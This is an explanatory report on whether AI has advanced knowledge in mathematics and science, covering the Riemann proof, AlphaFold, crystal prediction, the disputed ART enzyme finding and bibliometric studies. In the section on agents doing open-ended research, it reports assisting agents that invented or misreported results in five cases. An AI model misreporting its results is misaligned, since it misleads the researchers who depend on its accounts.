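Hadari and Koberda point out that once the Lean community had certified the Riemann proof, mathematicians still had to find out which of its ideas matter and where else they might lead. They use "making sense" to mean the slower process of fitting new ideas into the rest of mathematics, which may itself have to be revised. The discovery of hyperbolic geometry, for example, eventually changed what mathematicians meant by geometry.

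Alpöge said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke. Landymore (2026) puts the figure at 60,000 pages in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic worked with Claude to produce the compact version of about 76,000 lines. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), they also published a version of about 300,000 lines that was meant to be easier to follow, so the shortest proof is not necessarily the easiest to understand.

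Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Michael Rubinstein's account explains the main argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that are both highly divisible and limited in size. These properties conflict. For example, a whole number divisible by 1,000 must be either 0 or at least 1,000 in size. The argument also connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Tao had said in March that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need new mathematics or a new connection between fields. The proof seems to contain such a connection, but other mathematicians can use it only once they understand it.

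The 22 November version of Rubinstein's document was 265 pages long, and Techno-Science reports that several intermediate results still lacked proofs that researchers could readily follow. Two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, follow the formal proof step by step. AI systems wrote much of them, and people had not fully reviewed either one. A proof assistant checks the formal steps but not whether the accompanying prose describes them correctly, so a reader could correctly believe that the theorem is true but misunderstand why.

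On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to some of the Dedekind zeta functions, which play a similar role in larger number systems. According to Root.cz, the formal proof compiled but assumed three outside results as axioms, and someone still had to confirm that these matched the published theorems. Even if the extension is correct, it is evidence of human understanding only to the extent that people, rather than AI systems, worked out how to make it.

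On 2 December, Holtz (2026) published *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a short derivation that builds on the work of Sernau and Rubinstein. It shows how the hypothesis follows from an estimate about certain primes, and it restates what remains of that estimate in a simpler form. Holtz says that she does not derive one of the bounds the estimate needs. Her paper therefore makes it easier to see why the estimate implies the hypothesis, but readers still have to rely on the formal proof for part of why the estimate is true.

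## Whether AI use has increased what the empirical sciences know

Lean could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had written down every definition and rule that the proof had to obey. Nobody has such a list for a living cell, so biologists have to check a proposed answer against measurements. If nobody has made the relevant measurements, the answer can't be checked until someone does.

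Evidence for a correct theory can come long after the theory is proposed. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls the ancient objection that the stars should then seem to shift over the year, which nobody had observed. They do shift, but they are so far away that nobody measured the shift until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838. Observations can also fit the wrong theory better for a time. Tao points out that Copernicus's circular orbits fitted the observations less well than Ptolemy's system, and that only Kepler's version fitted them better than Ptolemy's.

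### Whether reasoning can replace experiments

Kevin Kelly's *Thinkism* (2008) argues against the expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine could solve scientific problems with few new measurements. Kelly holds that nobody, however clever, could work out how cells age just by reading all the published research, because the necessary data do not exist. Collecting them takes time because experiments can go no faster than the cell's metabolism. Simulations can run faster, but researchers still have to test them against real cells.

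Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) uses a story to make nearly the opposite argument. In a world full of Einsteins, the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second for about six weeks, and again every ten years. From a few such messages, people work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

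Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of data can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But at that rate, twenty bits could be enough to pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, and a single photograph contains millions of bits.

But the bits have to be relevant to the question. Three frames of a falling apple give one rough estimate of its acceleration. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by less than one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a 2023 post by a computational physicist, calls Yudkowsky's claim wrong or at least misleading. In the post's discussion, the physicist adds that Newton's law is much simpler to write down and compute. Yudkowsky had claimed only that the machine would consider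 general relativity, perhaps as less likely than Newton's theory. It may well do so, but to know which theory is right, it would need observations on which they disagree, such as the slow drift of Mercury's orbit.

The two arguments are therefore compatible. If two theories of ageing agree on everything anyone has measured, no reasoner, however intelligent, can tell which is correct. A better reasoner could still choose the most informative experiments and need fewer of them. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* attributes this reply to optimists about AI. The remaining disagreement is about how much undiscovered information existing data contain.

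As Tao says in the interview, six data points are not enough for a reliable conclusion. Kepler had data on only six planets when he discovered the law that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Johann Bode later promoted a rule for the distances, which fitted the same six planets if one allowed for a gap between Mars and Jupiter. Astronomers later found Uranus almost where the rule predicted, and the asteroid Ceres in the gap. But the rule also predicted that Neptune would be about 39 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and it is only 30 times as far, so Bode's rule was apparently a coincidence.

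Recent work in biology mostly supports Kelly. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the resulting viruses could overcome bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. But CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, reports that the main barrier to using such viruses as treatments is now building and screening them. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* describes molecules that Claude designed to attach to particular proteins, but in laboratory tests the designs for one of the targets attached only weakly.

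### Protein structures and protein folding

Kelly quoted an essay that imagined a superhuman AI solving the protein folding problem within hours. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists wanted to know what shape a given chain will take, what forces produce the shape and how the chain finds it so quickly. In 1969, Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that the chain can't be trying every possible shape. If each of 100 links could take three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes, and trying ten trillion per second would take more than 10²⁷ years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

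AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It compares the sequence with related sequences from other organisms. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. A neural network combines such clues with patterns it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured. At a contest in 2020, the organisers gave teams the sequences of proteins whose measured structures were still unpublished. The typical error in AlphaFold's predicted backbones was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

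AlphaFold's success partly supports Yudkowsky, because the measured protein structures contained regularities that people had not managed to use. It also supports Kelly, since biologists had spent about fifty years collecting those structures.

A biologist who looks up one of these predictions can often know a protein's shape without measuring it. AlphaFold has a good record on proteins like those it learned from, and it gives a confidence level for each part of the structure. In 2024, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions directly with experimental data. Many matched very closely, but even some of those given the highest confidence had parts in the wrong position or orientation. The researchers recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

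AlphaFold has added much less to the explanation of folding. It predicts the final shape of a protein chain but does not explain how the chain reaches that shape, although Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) calls it a solution of the "long-standing protein-folding problem". In 2022, Carlos Outeiral and colleagues tested whether the intermediate steps of AlphaFold and seven other programs resembled the paths that real proteins take. The steps contained some information about folding, but predicted it less well than a trivial method based on features such as the length of the chain. The result shows that researchers cannot simply treat the programs' steps as an explanation of folding. It is no criticism of the structures they predict, because the programs were not designed to reproduce folding paths.

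The network has probably still learned part of the relevant physics. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found in 2022 that AlphaFold could tell good structures from bad ones without the evolutionary comparisons, which suggests that it had learned a rough measure of which shapes have low energy. A later version, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how other molecules attach to proteins. But when researchers replaced the amino acids that hold a molecule in place, it often put the molecule in the same position anyway, as if it were reproducing familiar examples. People still have to find out what the network has learned before it can help them explain anything.

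### New crystals

Tao thinks AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, so the bottleneck in science is now testing them. In materials science, for example, DeepMind announced in November 2023 that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge".

GNoME looks for stable crystals, meaning ones that would not lower their energy by turning into other compounds of the same elements. It generates candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network estimates their energies. A slower calculation based on quantum mechanics then checks the promising ones, and the network learns from the results. GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with previously known materials. About 380,000 of them were still stable when also compared with one another.

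These are good predictions, but calculating that a crystal would be stable doesn't show that anyone can make it or that it would be useful. In 2024, the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were close relatives of known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also objected to calling the entries materials before anyone had shown a use for them.

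DeepMind reported that other laboratories had made 736 of the crystals GNoME predicted. This is some evidence that the method works, but those laboratories had not relied on the predictions, and nobody knows how many of the other predicted crystals people had tried and failed to make.

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, attempted a more direct test. Its researchers chose 58 compounds using stability calculations from DeepMind and a public database, and reported that the robots had made 41 of them in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the measurements and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. About two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds in which different elements are randomly distributed over the same positions in the crystal. The calculations had treated each element as having its own fixed position, so a known compound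 could look like a new one.

A similar dispute followed in 2025. Microsoft researchers made a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen that their AI system MatterGen had designed, and its stiffness was close to what they had asked for. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that it was the same as a compound described in 1972, which was in MatterGen's training data. If he is right, the experiment still showed that the system could pick out a compound with a desired property, but it did not produce a new compound.

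### An enzyme system that two groups found

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an unknown enzyme system. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a database. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that they collected more than 200,000 candidate enzymes, selected about 3,500 systems and chose roughly twenty to examine closely.

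One agent found short stretches of DNA repeating at regular intervals beside the gene for such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council the finding was "preliminary" but might be a new way to edit genes.

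Anthropic's biologists then looked at data other researchers published in 2022 from an infection with one of these viruses, and found that the repeats produced many small RNAs. When they put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria, the bacteria made small RNAs from them too. Perfil adds that the biologists had not shown that the supposed enzyme works as an enzyme or that it uses the RNAs to make DNA. Nobody knows what ART does. The search took less than a day, but more experiments are needed to find out whether ART can edit genes.

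Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNAs using the same 2022 data more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He says his group had not published these findings, but he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts about them to Claude. He fears that Anthropic may have trained later models on those drafts.

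In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists cannot read those conversations, and that it knew of no earlier publication on ART. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that the company also acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims credit for noticing the repeats beside the enzyme's gene and the system they might form.

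The overlap is weak evidence that Claude drew on Mestre's work, because anyone searching the same public sequences could notice the same repeats. But Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so they cannot verify the company's claim that Claude found the pattern independently.

If Mestre's account is right, his group already knew about the repeats and their RNAs, so Claude did not find something human experts had missed. Other scientists still learned of the system from Anthropic's announcement, because Mestre's group had not published. The pattern is also more likely to be real because two groups found it. Their evidence about the RNAs is only partly independent, since both used the 2022 data, but Anthropic's test in *E. coli* is a separate check.

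### Agents working on unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project, not just one part of it, such as searching a database for unusual patterns. They gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work.

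Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own computation and separate funds for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they gave the agents' two papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

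The agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Such tests can easily miss a real effect. For example, if a new method is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, compared with 50% for guessing, a test with 20 cases would miss the difference about seven times out of eight by the usual statistical standard. One agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, found that none worked and concluded that no such method could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

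Criticism did not help the agents much. AI-written reviews of their work contained many of the human graders' objections, including objections to the choice of data. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents stopped with more than half of their computing budget unspent.

The study has obvious limits. It covers only two papers, and the graders had answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. Rerunning one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures, so the result does not depend on one model. But newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, might do better.

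Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had misrepresented results to make the papers look better. In five cases, an assisting agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent caught the error each time. Even when reported honestly, a weak experiment adds little to what a field knows. First Proof's systems had done far better on research problems in mathematics, where the question was fixed in advance and a solution was either right or wrong. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents also had to decide what evidence would answer the question.

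### The record of 41 million papers

Individual cases cannot show how AI has affected science as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) is the largest attempt to measure this. It examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and used a language model to identify which ones had used AI, based on their titles and abstracts. The model's classifications agreed well with those of human experts, and it identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

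To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model that represents each paper as a point in 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers that used AI and batches of papers that did not, and compared how widely the points in each batch were spread.

| Measure | Result for AI users or papers that used AI |
|---|---|
| Papers per scientist per year | 3.02 times as many |
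| Citations per scientist per year | 4.84 times as many |
| Expected time before a junior scientist leads a project | 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 |
| Citations per paper per year | 98.7% more |
| Spread of topics in a batch of papers | 4.63% smaller |
| How often papers citing the same earlier paper also cite each other | 22% less |

Hao and colleagues conclude that AI helps individual scientists while narrowing science as a whole. They suggest that AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for instance, often have little data and could be neglected.

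The differences in output do not show that AI made anyone more productive. Scientists with good funding, large datasets and capable colleagues are more likely to adopt AI and would probably publish more anyway. If a single AI paper is enough to count a scientist as an AI user, those who publish more are also more likely to be counted. Suppose every paper had a 2% chance of using AI. Someone with five papers would have a 10% chance of counting as a user, and someone with fifty papers a 64% chance. AI users would have more papers on average even if AI had no effect. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes these explanations less likely to account for all of it, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish the cause.

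The evidence for narrowing has a different weakness. The 4.63% is the difference between papers that use AI and papers that don't, not a change in what a whole field studies. AI papers could cover a narrower range than other papers and still add new topics to the field. Some of the difference may also come from wording, since abstracts that mention neural networks resemble one another even when their subjects differ. AI papers were also under 1% of the total, so their clustering could not have directly narrowed a whole field by much over this period.

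"AI" also has a broad meaning in this study, where the most common methods included principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901. The data on language models cover only the years since 2023, and Hao and colleagues call that part of the analysis preliminary. The study therefore provides little evidence about agents like those that found ART.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. It links AI use to more novel papers and more citations, depending on how researchers use it. On some measures, the association was strongest for work that adapted AI to the needs of a particular science. Both studies could be right. If a hundred laboratories each applied the same kind of network to a different set of protein data, every paper might contain a new combination of ideas, but together they would cover a small area. The second study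 has the same difficulty with causes as the first, and it measures novelty indirectly.

Neither study measures knowledge. A paper can attract many citations because its method is popular, and a wrong result can be novel. Finding out whether AI has increased what a field knows would require checking how often its AI-assisted findings hold up in new experiments, compared with findings made without AI.

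### Illusions of understanding

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett proposed in a 2024 article in *Nature* that AI could lead scientists to "produce more but understand less". They describe three illusions:

- Scientists may think they understand something more deeply than they do because they have a tool that predicts it well.
- They may think they are exploring every hypothesis worth testing, when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools.
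- They may think that AI has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and the choices of its makers.

The article gives reasons to expect these illusions but reports no experiment of its own, so they are best treated as hypotheses. The findings of Hao and colleagues fit the second if AI does draw researchers towards data-rich topics. But an illusion is a mistaken belief, and publication records cannot show what scientists believe. They might know that they are neglecting some questions and have decided that the others are more promising.

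Psychologists have tested something closer to the first illusion, though not with AI tools for science. In 2015, Matthew Fisher and colleagues asked people to look up explanations online. Afterwards, they rated their ability to explain unrelated topics higher than a control group rated its own. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues later gave logic problems to 246 people to solve with ChatGPT, and the participants overestimated their scores by an average of about four points out of twenty. The experiment had no comparable group working unaided, so it can't show how much of that overconfidence came from the AI. The Turkish students who had practised with GPT Tutor were overconfident too.

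None of these people were scientists working in their own field, where colleagues and failed experiments may correct scientists who overestimate their understanding. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by randomly giving some biologists a predictive tool such as AlphaFold and asking everyone to rate how well they understood a protein, then explain how it works and predict the effect of a mutation nobody had tested. If the biologists with the tool rated themselves higher but explained and predicted no better, that would be good evidence of an illusion. If their explanations and predictions improved as much as their ratings, the tool would have increased their understanding.
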